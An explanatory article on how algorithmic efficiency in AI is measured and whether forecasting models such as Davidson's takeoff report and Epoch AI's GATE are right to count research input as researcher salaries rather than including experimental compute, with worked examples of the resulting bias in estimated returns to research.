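# Whether researchers or compute drive algorithmic progress in AI, and when research spending can be modelled as salaries

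## What are algorithmic progress and research input?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in methods that reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Developers train a modern AI system by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over text, images and other data to gradually adjust the system's internal settings until it performs well. The total number of these operations is the training compute. A developer who wants a better system can buy more compute or find a way to get more out of the compute they have, and the leading companies have done both for more than a decade.

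To predict how fast AI will improve, forecasters need some account of where better methods come from. Researchers come up with ideas and write the code, but they also need compute to test those ideas. Several influential forecasting models nevertheless count only the researchers, and measure them by their pay. Whether that simplification is safe depends on how much compute contributes to progress, and on whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of it.

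Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Suppose one developer needs 100 units of compute to build a system that passes a certain exam, and another later gets the same mark with 25. If A was 1 at the start, it is now 4. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A this way and gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The time it takes to train a model to GPT-2's level fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5× a year.

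A developer who still has 100 units can now do what would have taken 400 units under the old methods. The developer's effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by A, is therefore 400 units. The annual growth factors of physical compute and A multiply too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about 5× a year. If A also triples each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year.

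The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts nearly everything except hardware as software, including model architecture, training procedures and how developers obtain good data. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Anson Ho thinks better data accounts for most of the gains. All of these improvements raise A as defined above.

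### How fast efficiency rises

Nobody observes A directly, so researchers infer it from models that companies have released. For each model, they need the training compute, the release date and a capability score.

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with successively less compute, and fit a line through them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does this at many levels of capability and averages the slopes with subjective weights. Another method is to fit a statistical model that links capability to compute and date. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) does this for 231 language models, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines a statistical model with direct comparisons between pairs of models. Whitfill,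 Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the length of the software tasks that models can complete and how that length rises with compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling cost of running models, uses only openly available models to remove the effect of competition, and divides out the fall in hardware prices.

| Source | Gain in efficiency per year | Basis |
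|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2024) | about 3× | statistical model, pre-training only |
| *The Price of Progress* | about 3× | prices for running open models |
| Whitfill and colleagues | about 3.5× | task length against compute |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× or 20×, depending on the regression; median of 10× from direct comparison | statistical models and matched pairs |
| Ho | 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50× | personal judgement after a survey of the estimates |
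| MIRI | about 60× | lines through the most compute-efficient models |

Informal guesses fall towards the lower end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that put progress at about 4× a year. Forethought settles on a doubling every six months, which is also 4× a year.

The ranges around these figures are wide and have been getting wider. Epoch's 2024 paper found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or about 1.8× to 5.3× a year. Ho reports that updating the data widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives direct comparisons ranging from 2× to 400×, but calls that method "quite unreliable".

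Much of the disagreement comes from a lack of data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so a trend line may be based on only a few data points, and one unusual pair can badly distort it. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Ho notes that, taken at face value, this would imply a 5^12-fold gain in a year. The statistical models have a different weakness. The one Ho helped build assigns every laboratory the same software quality on any given date, which is plainly untrue. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

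The studies also differ in what they count. Epoch's 2024 figure leaves out post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning system. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, produces a capable model with little compute, but the usual accounts leave out the compute that went into the large model. Some gains appear only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues take rates of 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

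This evidence supports little more precision than "several times a year". Later calculations most often use 3×, largely because it came from an early, careful paper, but that figure may well be too low for training as a whole.

### What an idea needs on its way to a released model

AI companies use compute for more than one purpose, and whether research spending can be modelled as salaries depends on distinguishing these purposes. For example, a researcher might think of a new way for a language model to weigh the earlier words in a passage.

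At first, working on an idea for improving an algorithm takes almost nothing but a researcher's time. She reads, argues with colleagues, and spends a week or two writing code. Then she trains a few small models with the change and a few without it, and compares them. Each run may use a tiny fraction of the compute that goes into a commercial system, but she needs many runs because most ideas fail and the rest need adjusting. She still decides what to try next, but she needs compute to find out whether it works.

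If the small tests look good, the team still has to find out whether the gain holds in a much larger model, which takes more than good ideas. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Testing only at small scale can also lead a laboratory to reject very good ideas. Ho suggests that training a model on human feedback, or training it to reason step by step, would probably have been wasted effort on something as small as GPT-2, though both became important in far larger models.

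All the compute used in the small and large tests is research compute, written K. If the idea passes, the company builds it into the final training run of its next model, along with dozens of other changes, and that run uses training compute. Once the model is on sale, answering customers' questions uses inference compute. The boundary between research and training compute depends partly on how runs are classified. Cunningham and colleagues describe experimental compute as training that did not directly affect the weights (the internal settings) of a public product, so a large trial run counts as research even if it costs as much as a final one. Inference compute can also go into research, when researchers have AI systems write code or propose experiments.

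The final training run applies methods that research has already found. Only the steps before it produce new methods, and they use research labour (L), the amount of human research work, and research compute (K). Together, L and K make up the research input (E).

### The idea production function

Economists modelled how research input produces progress long before anyone applied the model to AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) splits economic growth into the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. The number of researchers has been rising and their productivity falling, so it takes more and more of them to keep growth constant.

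The formula behind that finding goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, and economists call it an idea production function. In words: methods improve faster when more research is going on, though less than proportionally if researchers get in one another's way, and they improve more slowly the more of the easy ideas earlier researchers have already used up. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it like this, with E in place of their letter for the input:

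(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · E^λ · A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, the proportion by which A rises per unit of time. On the right, θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

The exponent λ sets the parallelisation penalty. At λ = 1 there is no penalty, and doubling the research input doubles the pace. At λ = 0.5, doubling the input multiplies the pace by only 1.41 (the square root of 2), because teams duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of virtual researchers might be limited by how well research can be divided up and recombined.

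The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. In the exam example, A rose from 1 to 4. If β = 0.5, the term A^(−β) fell from 1 to 0.5, so the same research input now yields half the growth rate. Restoring the earlier rate requires doubling E^λ, which takes four times the research input if λ is also 0.5.

That relation between the two growth rates is what the returns to research, r, capture. For A to grow steadily, E^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β, which means that λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged:

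r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E)

When research input grows at a steady rate, the cumulative total of all past input grows at that same rate. r can therefore be read as the number of times A doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Suppose a field has put in 1,000 units of research input so far, has cut the compute needed for the exam to 25 units, and then puts in another 1,000 units of research input. If r = 1, efficiency doubles and the exam takes 12.5 units of compute. If r = 2, efficiency doubles twice and the exam takes 6.25 units. If r = 0.5, efficiency rises by half a doubling, a factor of 1.41, and the exam takes about 17.7 units.

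Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) considers a world in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Better methods then amount to more researchers, who find still better methods. In the model, this process speeds up without limit if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Estimates of r are rough. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records, Epoch AI gives about 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, compared with 0.32 or 0.25 for the American economy as a whole. The median estimates for four other areas of software, including computer vision, are above 1, but they rest on much poorer data. For AI itself, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research input have each been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. If efficiency grew 10× a year instead, which is Ho's figure,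 and research input still tripled, r would be about 2.1.

The results depend on how E is measured. For the chess program, the researchers measured input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes; for the other four areas, they counted people publishing papers. Erdil and colleagues warn that the choice of measure can mislead, and software is one of their examples. Someone who measures input by the number of researchers may miss that growing compute for experiments also contributed to the progress.

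### Combining people and machines

To put both into E, a modeller has to say how they combine. The simplest choice is the Cobb-Douglas form, which economists named after the two men who made it popular:

E = K^γ · L^(1−γ)

Here γ is the compute share, a number between 0 and 1. If research compute rises by 1%, research input (E) rises by γ per cent. With γ = 0.5, doubling the researchers while keeping compute fixed multiplies E by 1.41, and doubling both doubles E. The formula assumes that γ stays the same whatever the ratio of researchers to compute. With γ = 0.5, even a laboratory with a thousand researchers per chip would get 0.5% more research input from 1% more researchers.

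Whether that is believable depends on how easily one input can replace the other. In a bakery, a kneading machine and a baker's labour are substitutes, because if the machine breaks down, the owner can hire another baker to knead by hand. Bakers and ovens are complements. With one oven, a second baker helps somewhat, but a tenth adds little because the oven limits how much bread can be baked. The question for AI is whether researchers can replace the compute used for experiments, as bakers can replace a kneading machine, or whether they need it as bakers need an oven.

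Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more general form that can cover either case, with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

E = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. In the following example, K, L and E all start at 1, γ is 0.5, and the number of researchers increases while research compute stays fixed.

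| How labour and compute combine | E with 10 times the labour | E with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 3.2 | 10 |
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 4.3 | 30 |
| Labour only (E = L) | 10 | 100 |

In the top row, research input can never exceed 2, however many people the laboratory hires. The tenfold rise in labour also raises the compute share from 50% to about 91% in that row, because compute has become the scarce input. With substitutes, the compute share falls to about 24%. In this general form, γ therefore equals the compute share only at the starting point.

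Some evidence from outside AI suggests that research equipment and research labour are complements. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimate σ between the two in the United States at 0.7 to 0.8, using patent applications from 1968 to 2019 to measure ideas. This is only weak evidence about AI, because laboratory equipment in general is not the same as a cluster of AI chips.

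A model that counts only salaries uses the bottom row. It sets E equal to L, which is equivalent to setting γ to zero, and takes L from the wage bill, the number of researchers times their average pay. Epoch AI concedes that its own argument on runaway progress rests on the assumption that cognitive labour alone drives efficiency, and that it overstates the case if experiments matter a good deal. Whitfill and colleagues instead make experimental compute the only input in their main model, mostly because this is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple.

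The choice of input measure changes the estimate of r from past data. Suppose that, over a period of steady growth, a laboratory doubled its researchers at constant pay and increased its research compute tenfold, while its efficiency, A, rose fourfold. Counting only salaries gives an r of 2, because efficiency doubled twice while input doubled once. With a Cobb-Douglas mix and γ at 0.5, input rose about 4.5-fold and r is 0.93. With compute as the only input, r is 0.6.

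## Why have forecasting models counted software research as salaries?

Economists use pay to compare research budgets from different decades. A million dollars hires fewer engineers today than it did in 1970, because prices have risen and skilled people earn more in real terms. Bloom and colleagues, who found research productivity falling in the United States, correct for both by dividing each year's research spending by the pay of a highly skilled worker that year, and call the result the effective number of researchers.

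Suppose an industry spends $10 million on research in a year when a typical graduate earns $50,000, and $40 million a generation later, when a graduate earns $100,000. Its spending has quadrupled, but its effective number of researchers has doubled, from 200 to 400. If its products improve at the same percentage rate in both years, each researcher has become half as productive. Someone who used raw dollars would conclude that productivity had fallen by three quarters.

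A research budget normally pays for equipment and materials as well as people. When these economists divide it by a wage, they use the wage only as a unit of account, and the result is the number of workers the whole budget could have hired. AI forecasters had no long series of budgets to divide, so they counted people instead, which left out the other costs of research.

### From paper authors to an estimate of r

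In his dissertation, Tamay Besiroglu, who later worked at Epoch AI, counted the authors publishing in three subfields of machine learning and multiplied the number from each country by the average pay of scientists there. The resulting series is in dollars, but it depends only on the number of authors in each country and scientists' pay there, so it would not change if a laboratory bought ten times as many chips without hiring anyone.

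Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) used this series in a forecast. Davidson estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to automate all of them. The summary published by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, gives a median of about three years. The estimate comes from a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model, in which AI automates more tasks as the effective compute of the largest training run grows. Effective compute is the dollars spent on the run multiplied by the compute each dollar buys and by algorithmic efficiency. Projecting algorithmic efficiency requires a forecast of research input and a value for r, the returns to research.

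Besiroglu's figures include inflation, so Davidson first adjusts them downwards. For the output side he turns to *AI and Efficiency*, a study by OpenAI of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The training compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, which means that efficiency grew at 52% a year. (Davidson uses continuous growth rates, which are lower than the rise over a full year. Here, 52% corresponds to an annual rise of 68%.) He divides this by the growth of research input in computer vision, the field AlexNet belongs to:

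r = 52% / 20% ≈ 2.6

Davidson uses a value of about 2.5 for this. He leaves out the parallelisation penalty, and an appendix explains why the omission is mostly harmless. The historical data determine only the combined effect of the penalty and diminishing returns, so a modeller who assumes a larger penalty must also assume milder diminishing returns. If research input grows steadily, the forecast is the same either way.

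Davidson then halves the estimate to 1.25. He follows an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, known as Bio Anchors, which assumes that progress towards AI able to do all cognitive work will be about half as fast as progress on image recognition. Researchers working on a standard image test find out quickly whether a change has helped, and Cotra expects them to be less efficient at reducing the compute needed for something nobody has built before. Davidson adds that people may tend to measure progress in the areas where it is fastest. As a reason against halving, he says that some new methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

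The choice of subfield matters about as much as the halving. The table shows Davidson's inflation-adjusted growth rates and the r each would give with the same numerator of 52%.

| Subfield | Growth in research input per year, 2012–2020 | r | r after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 20% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Natural language processing | 36% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Machine learning on graphs | 42% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

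Only the first row compares figures from the same field, because the 52% comes from image recognition. But the model is meant to forecast AI in general, and language models have since become the main line of AI development. With the language figure and the same halving, r falls below 1, the threshold for runaway progress. Davidson acknowledges that the figure for graphs would probably have led him to a lower r, and his simulations draw r from a wide range of 0.8 to 5. Using an r of 2.5 instead of 1.25 would make fully capable AI arrive about three years earlier.

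Davidson also doubts the author series. The number of distinct authors may not match changes in the number of full-time researchers, since someone who publishes once and leaves counts the same as someone who works in the field all year. Weighting authors by average national pay is meant to capture quality, but it gives the mostly young newcomers in each country the same weight as experienced scientists. He suspects that input grew more slowly than the table shows. If the true rate for vision was 15%, for example, r would be about 3.5 before halving.

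Davidson supposes that governments and companies will at some point "wake up" to the economic value of advanced AI, after which research input will grow by 25% a year. Multiplying by 1.25 gives growth in algorithmic efficiency of 31% a year, or a factor of ten in about seven and a half years. In Open Philanthropy's summary, total effective compute grows much faster, by a factor of ten every year and a half at first and every two and a half years later. Human software research therefore supplies about a fifth of the early growth and a third of the later growth. An error in r has a limited effect on this stage of the forecast, but a much larger one once AI systems start doing the research.

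### What the dollars could have paid for

For the period in which people do nearly all the research, the *Takeoff speeds report* gives this equation:

I_S = L_S

I_S is the annual input to software research, and L_S is "the number of human software workers". In the notation used so far, this is E = L. As AI takes over more tasks, a second term for the compute that runs AI workers gradually replaces L_S.

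Davidson has estimated r in dollars and now needs to convert spending into a number of workers. He assumes that real salaries rise by 2% a year and subtracts this from the growth in spending, so 25% growth in spending becomes 23% growth in the number of researchers. This is correct if all the spending goes to salaries, but if half of it bought chips, salary growth alone would not be enough to make the conversion.

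The report's spending figures are harder to interpret as salaries. Davidson describes his section on investment as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", and the guesses vary. He puts annual spending on software workers for the most advanced AI at $10 billion to $100 billion, but later restates the guess as $10 billion to $20 billion for AI software. Elsewhere he supposes that there are 20,000 high-quality researchers, in which case the narrower range would be $500,000 to $1 million per researcher.

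A sought-after researcher might earn a million dollars a year, but that is implausible as average pay across a whole field. Davidson starts from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which he credits with about 1,000 employees and annual spending of about $1 billion, and scales up both numbers to cover the field. The million dollars per head is therefore DeepMind's total spending divided by its staff. A company's total spending covers more than wages, so the sum that Davidson describes as spending on software workers is a guess at budgets.

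The Full Takeoff Model starts from 1.6 million people working on AI software in 2022. Davidson gets this number by multiplying the world's population by the share of world output that goes to software research, 0.02%. In effect, he divides the research budget by average world income per head. This is a crude version of the method used by Bloom and colleagues, who divide by the pay of skilled workers. He admits that the result is 10 to 100 times too high, because these workers earn far more than average and because the industry's capital costs per person are unusually high. In giving the second reason, he acknowledges that much of the money does not go to people.

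None of this changes Davidson's estimate of r, which depends only on growth rates. Budgets of $1 million and $100,000 per researcher give the same r if they grow equally fast. Davidson also expects the inflated headcount to make little difference to the simulation, because the usual obstacle to automating a task there is training a capable enough system. There is normally enough compute to run the copies needed to replace the workers. It is still unclear whether non-salary spending has grown at the same rate as salaries.

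### Where experiments enter the Full Takeoff Model

In a footnote to the equation for human research, Davidson asks whether people do all the work of developing software. He writes, "Perhaps conducting AI experiments is a crucial part of the process", and adds that computers already perform that task. He refers the reader to an appendix identified only as "TODO".

The rest of the footnote concerns a different use of computers. In the full model, machines do a small percentage of software tasks from the start, even if experiments do not count as part of software development. Davidson has in mind calculators and spreadsheets, which do some of programmers' thinking for them. He gives these tools a small role because they account for only a small part of spending on software development. That rule is reasonable for spreadsheets, but applying it to experiments would give compute a role equal to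 its share of research spending, which could be large.

Davidson also notes in the main text that the simulated Full Takeoff Model assigns a constant fraction of software research tasks to physical compute, as opposed to effective compute, and that he omits this from the equation for simplicity. Doubling the researchers without adding chips therefore less than doubles research input. Experiments fit the description of these tasks well, since they have to run on physical chips however clever the researchers are.

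Experiments seem to play a smaller role in other passages. According to another footnote, the simulation omits bottlenecks from computational experiments. In a third, physical capital performs 30% of the tasks in hardware research and none in software research, although "capital" there may mean laboratory equipment rather than computers. The report is a working draft with several unfinished passages, so these statements may come from different versions of the model.

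Davidson does include capital in his model of chip research, because engineers have to test materials and new designs. He sets its share at 30%, based on his estimate that labour makes up 65% of the costs of research in general, and perhaps as much as 90%. AI researchers also have to test their designs, such as the new way for a language model to weigh words described earlier. To calculate capital's share for software in the same way, he would have needed figures for what laboratories spend on experiments.

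Davidson therefore uses the equation with only workers in it to estimate r and to explain the model, but his simulation also includes compute for experiments. This is not fully consistent, because if that compute helped produce the historical gains, an r estimated as if workers produced all of them is wrong for a model where compute also contributes.

### Chess tests, authors and the GATE model

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho tried to estimate r with better data. Their best case is the chess program Stockfish, whose developers record how much each update raises its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. The researchers calculated how much extra computing time would have produced the same gain, to express each improvement as a gain in efficiency. Epoch AI reports an r of 0.83 for chess. The conventional 95% interval for this estimate is roughly 0.54 to 1.12, which includes the threshold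 of 1.

This estimate uses the number of tests on proposed changes as its measure of research input. In each test, computers play the altered program against the existing one over many games. The number of tests depends on both how many changes people propose and how much computing is available to try them. The best-documented estimate of r for software is therefore based on counting experiments, and it is lower than the estimates based on counting people.

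Those other estimates cover computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of constraints) and SAT solvers (programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true). For each field, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which they compared with growth in the number of authors. They started with a broad range of possible values for r and updated it on this one data point. None of the four medians was significantly above 1. Epoch AI puts more weight on the chess result because the researchers couldn't check whether the model fit with only one data point per field.

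The data for the four fields also measure slightly different things. The vision data measure the compute needed for training, while the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs to learn. Neither corresponds exactly to the cost of running an AI researcher, which is what matters for the threshold of 1. Epoch AI also points out that software and hardware have improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster machines let researchers explore more complex ideas.

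Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the world economy, builds on Davidson's work and these estimates. It uses the idea production function described earlier, with total dollar investment in software research as the input. The developers chose this input to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately. In principle, those dollars could pay for researchers, chips or AI systems that do research.

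*GATE* needs a starting value for the world's spending on software research at the start of 2025, and it estimates this from researchers' salaries "since algorithmic improvements are mainly driven by researcher effort at present". It takes a count of about 20,000 people who published machine learning papers in 2019, then assumes that the field has grown to 50,000 and that each researcher earns $100,000 a year, which gives $5 billion. One heading gives $10 billion, but the table of parameters and the later arithmetic both use $5 billion. The starting value therefore covers only wages, although the model's formula covers all research spending.

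The distinction matters because *GATE* simulates a planner who decides how much to invest in each part of AI. The model starts with annual investment of $200 billion in compute and $5 billion in software research. The planner could multiply software research by ten for an extra $45 billion, less than a quarter of the compute budget. If ten times as much research also required ten times as many experiments, the real cost would be considerably higher.

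What limits the planner is a low return on the extra money. From the chess study, the *GATE* developers take a λ of about 0.4, which they describe as the return to human labour, although the underlying data count tests. They multiply it by 0.35, their estimate of how much research labour rises when spending rises by 1%, to get 0.14. A tenfold increase in spending then makes progress only 38% faster. (The parameter table lists a default of 0.0625 instead, which would make it 15% faster, but the developers' calculation of the equation's constant uses 0.14.)

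The factor of 0.35 makes sense if money can only speed up research by hiring people, since good researchers are scarce and a larger budget mostly raises their pay. But a laboratory that cannot find more researchers might still buy more compute for those it has. Multiplying the two numbers leaves out that option, even though the input is supposed to be total investment.

For the returns to research, *GATE* uses 1.25, which its developers take as typical of the software fields that Erdil and colleagues studied. Davidson uses the same figure, but the agreement is weak evidence that it is right. Davidson reached it by halving an estimate, based on a judgement about the future, and both sources rely on author counts for computer vision. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the chosen assumptions, not as its own forecasts.

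### The case for counting people

*GATE* gives the most direct argument for starting with people, which is that researchers are the main source of better algorithms. Experiments on a cluster of chips can show that one version of a model learns faster than another, but for most of the field's history a person had to think of both versions and decide they were worth comparing. Two laboratories with the same hardware can also make very different progress if one has better researchers. This is a good reason to include labour in any measure of research input, but it doesn't justify leaving out the compute used to test ideas.

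A second argument is that researchers are scarce. Davidson predicts that someone trying to spend $100 billion on AI software researchers would run out of talent long before running out of money, because a small field needs time to attract and train people. He therefore tries to leave rising pay out of his measure. If salaries double and the number of researchers stays the same, he counts no increase in research input. On this view, forecasting software progress mostly means forecasting how quickly the field can find new researchers, and growth of 25% a year is already ambitious. The argument is weaker if laboratories can buy chips more easily than they can train people, and can use those chips to make their existing staff more productive.

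Data on researchers and their salaries is also easier to find than data on research compute. Papers list their authors and dates, and governments publish what scientists earn, so anyone can reconstruct the growth of a research field long afterwards. Davidson's figures for spending on chip research go back to 1970. Others can check a count of authors, though it may still measure the wrong thing. AI companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for experiments, so a modeller who included research compute in 2023 would have had to guess most of the series.

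Headcounts also suit the question these models address. If 20,000 researchers take two years to double algorithmic efficiency, the doubling requires 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson can then estimate how much more work later doublings will need and compare it with the number of AI workers that a given stock of chips could run. That comparison would be much harder if the unit also included experiments.

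Finally, experiments used to be cheap. OpenAI's GPT-1, a language model from 2018, took about 10^19 operations to train. That much computing would cost about $28 at the rental price Davidson quotes for a standard AI chip, which is $1 an hour for 10^14 operations a second. It would have cost more on the slower chips of 2018, but a researcher could have repeated the run many times for a small fraction of a year's salary. When experiments cost so little, leaving them out of the research budget hardly matters.

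That had begun to change before the end of the period Davidson's estimate covers. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, had roughly as many adjustable settings as GPT-1 but took about 20,000 times as much computing to train. At the same price, that would cost more than $500,000. PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, cost around $10 million to train. Most experiments are far smaller than these final runs, but large-scale trials have to grow as the final runs do. Between 2012 and 2018, according to Davidson, the compute in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold, while his measure of research input in computer vision rose about 3.3-fold.

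## When does a wage bill measure research input correctly?

If compute for experiments grew even partly in step with the largest training runs, a forecaster who counts only people overestimates r. The size of the error depends on the compute share, γ, and on how much faster compute grew than labour.

### How leaving out compute changes r

Suppose that everything grows at a steady rate. Let g_A be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and let g_E, g_K and g_L be the growth rates of research input, research compute and research labour. On such a path, efficiency grows r times as fast as research input:

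g_A = r · g_E

In the Cobb-Douglas form, E = K^γ · L^(1−γ), research input grows at a weighted average of the rates for compute and labour. (Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a quantity's growth rate is the rate at which its logarithm rises.)

g_E = γ · g_K + (1−γ) · g_L

A modeller who sees only labour divides g_A by g_L instead of g_E. Calling the result r_L, and substituting the two equations above:

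r_L = g_A / g_L = r · [(1−γ) + γ · (g_K / g_L)]

The term in square brackets is the bias factor. If γ is 0.5 and compute grows three times as fast as labour, the factor is 2, so the modeller's estimate of r is twice the true value.

The shortcut is harmless when γ is close to zero, because the bracket is then close to 1 however fast compute grows. It is also harmless when compute and labour grow at the same rate, whatever γ is. A bakery chain that always installs one oven for every four bakers can measure its growth by counting bakers, even though they can't bake without ovens. r_L is too high when compute grows faster than labour and too low when compute grows more slowly.

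Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that r is 1 relies on the assumption that staff and compute both triple every year. They do not know how laboratories divide their research spending, but with equal growth any weights give the same average. In the data they cite, total staff at leading laboratories has grown by a factor of two to three a year and the world's stock of AI computing power by about 3.3, so the answer could be somewhat different. With γ at 0.4, the bias factor is only 1.03 if staff tripled but 1.29 if it doubled. Neither series measures research input exactly, since total staff includes people who do no research and the world's chips also serve customers.

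A biased r can still give correct forecasts, as long as the ratio of compute growth to labour growth stays the same as in the past. The modeller multiplies r_L by the expected growth of labour, and r_L already contains that ratio. A labour-only forecast therefore includes an unstated assumption about compute. When Davidson expects human research input to grow by 25% a year instead of the 20% he found for computer vision, a labour-only reading of his model implies that the growth rate of research compute also rises by a quarter.

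Cunningham and colleagues show that dividing the growth rates gives r exactly only when efficiency grows at a constant rate. If a laboratory has just begun hiring and buying chips much faster, efficiency growth is still rising to its new rate, so the division gives too low an r. They think past progress has been smooth enough for the approximation, but do not expect it to hold if AI systems begin to speed up research substantially. Erdil and colleagues find that the method also works for less regular growth if research input keeps rising and λ is large (a mild parallelisation penalty), but that it can mislead when λ is small.

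### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative guesses about language-model research. Suppose that each year the quality-adjusted number of researchers doubles, research compute grows fourfold and efficiency grows threefold. Suppose also that, because of the parallelisation penalty, doubling the researchers is equivalent to only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as much labour. Finally, suppose that with a tenth of their compute, researchers would progress about 2.5 times more slowly. This gives a γ of 0.4, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5.

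| Quantity | Growth factor per year | Growth rate (natural logarithm of the factor) |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| Research compute | 4 | 1.39 |
| Research input, with γ = 0.4 | 2.31 | 0.84 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 1.10 |

The division has to use the growth rates in the last column because the ratio of the logarithms is the same over any period. Dividing the growth factors instead would give 3/1.6, or about 1.9, over one year but 9/2.56, or about 3.5, over two.

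With labour alone, r is 1.10/0.47 = 2.34. With both inputs, it is 1.10/0.84 = 1.31. The bias formula gives the same answer. Its bracketed term is 0.6 + 0.4 × (1.39/0.47) = 1.78, and 2.34/1.78 = 1.31.

Labour's part of this return is 0.6 × 1.31 = 0.79. If research compute stayed constant, each doubling of cumulative labour would double efficiency 0.79 times. When AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, 0.79 is the return to compare with the threshold of 1. It falls below the threshold, whereas the labour-only estimate of 2.34 is well above it.

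The next table varies γ and holds the three growth rates fixed. A modeller who counts only labour gets 2.34 in every row because the labour and efficiency data do not change.

| γ | r with both inputs | Labour's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 0.2 | 1.68 | 1.35 |
| 0.4 | 1.31 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 1.08 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0 |

Even a small compute share makes a considerable difference, because compute grows about three times as fast as labour in this example. A higher γ reduces both r and labour's fraction of it, so labour's part falls faster than r does and drops below 1 when γ passes about 0.31.

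The results also depend on how fast efficiency grows, which is very uncertain. With γ at 0.4, labour's part would be 0.99 if efficiency grew fourfold a year and 1.65 if it grew tenfold, which is Ho's figure. The bias factor stays at 1.78 in both cases because it depends only on the inputs.

The estimates also depend on the unit of labour. This example applies the parallelisation penalty to labour before combining it with compute, whereas the idea production function described earlier applies it to research input as a whole. Using the plain doubling of staff instead would give an estimate of 1.58 with labour alone and 1.13 with both inputs. Either convention can work, but the modeller must use the same one to estimate r and to forecast with it.

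The labour-only fit can still forecast well when labour and compute growth slow in proportion. If both growth rates halve, labour grows by a factor of 1.26 a year and compute doubles. The labour-only model and the model with both inputs then each predict that efficiency will grow by a factor of 1.73 a year. But if only compute growth slows, the labour-only model still predicts threefold growth a year.

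The example also keeps γ constant. The Cobb-Douglas form has been common in this kind of work, and *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used it to combine scientists with "computational capital". But *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) attributes the form's popularity partly to convenience and lists constant elasticities among its restrictive assumptions.

If labour and compute are complements, the compute share falls as compute outgrows labour. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and the growth rates above, it would fall from 40% to 21% after one year and to 4% after three. Researchers would by then be the bottleneck, so counting only researchers would be nearly right, unless a sudden increase in labour made compute scarce again.

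### When pay rises and headcount does not

The formula uses quantities of labour and compute, but forecasters often have only spending figures in dollars. The growth rate of a wage bill is the sum of the growth rates of headcount and average pay. If a laboratory doubles everyone's pay and hires nobody, its wage bill doubles without any extra research. A modeller who ignores the pay rise overestimates the growth of research labour and therefore underestimates r.

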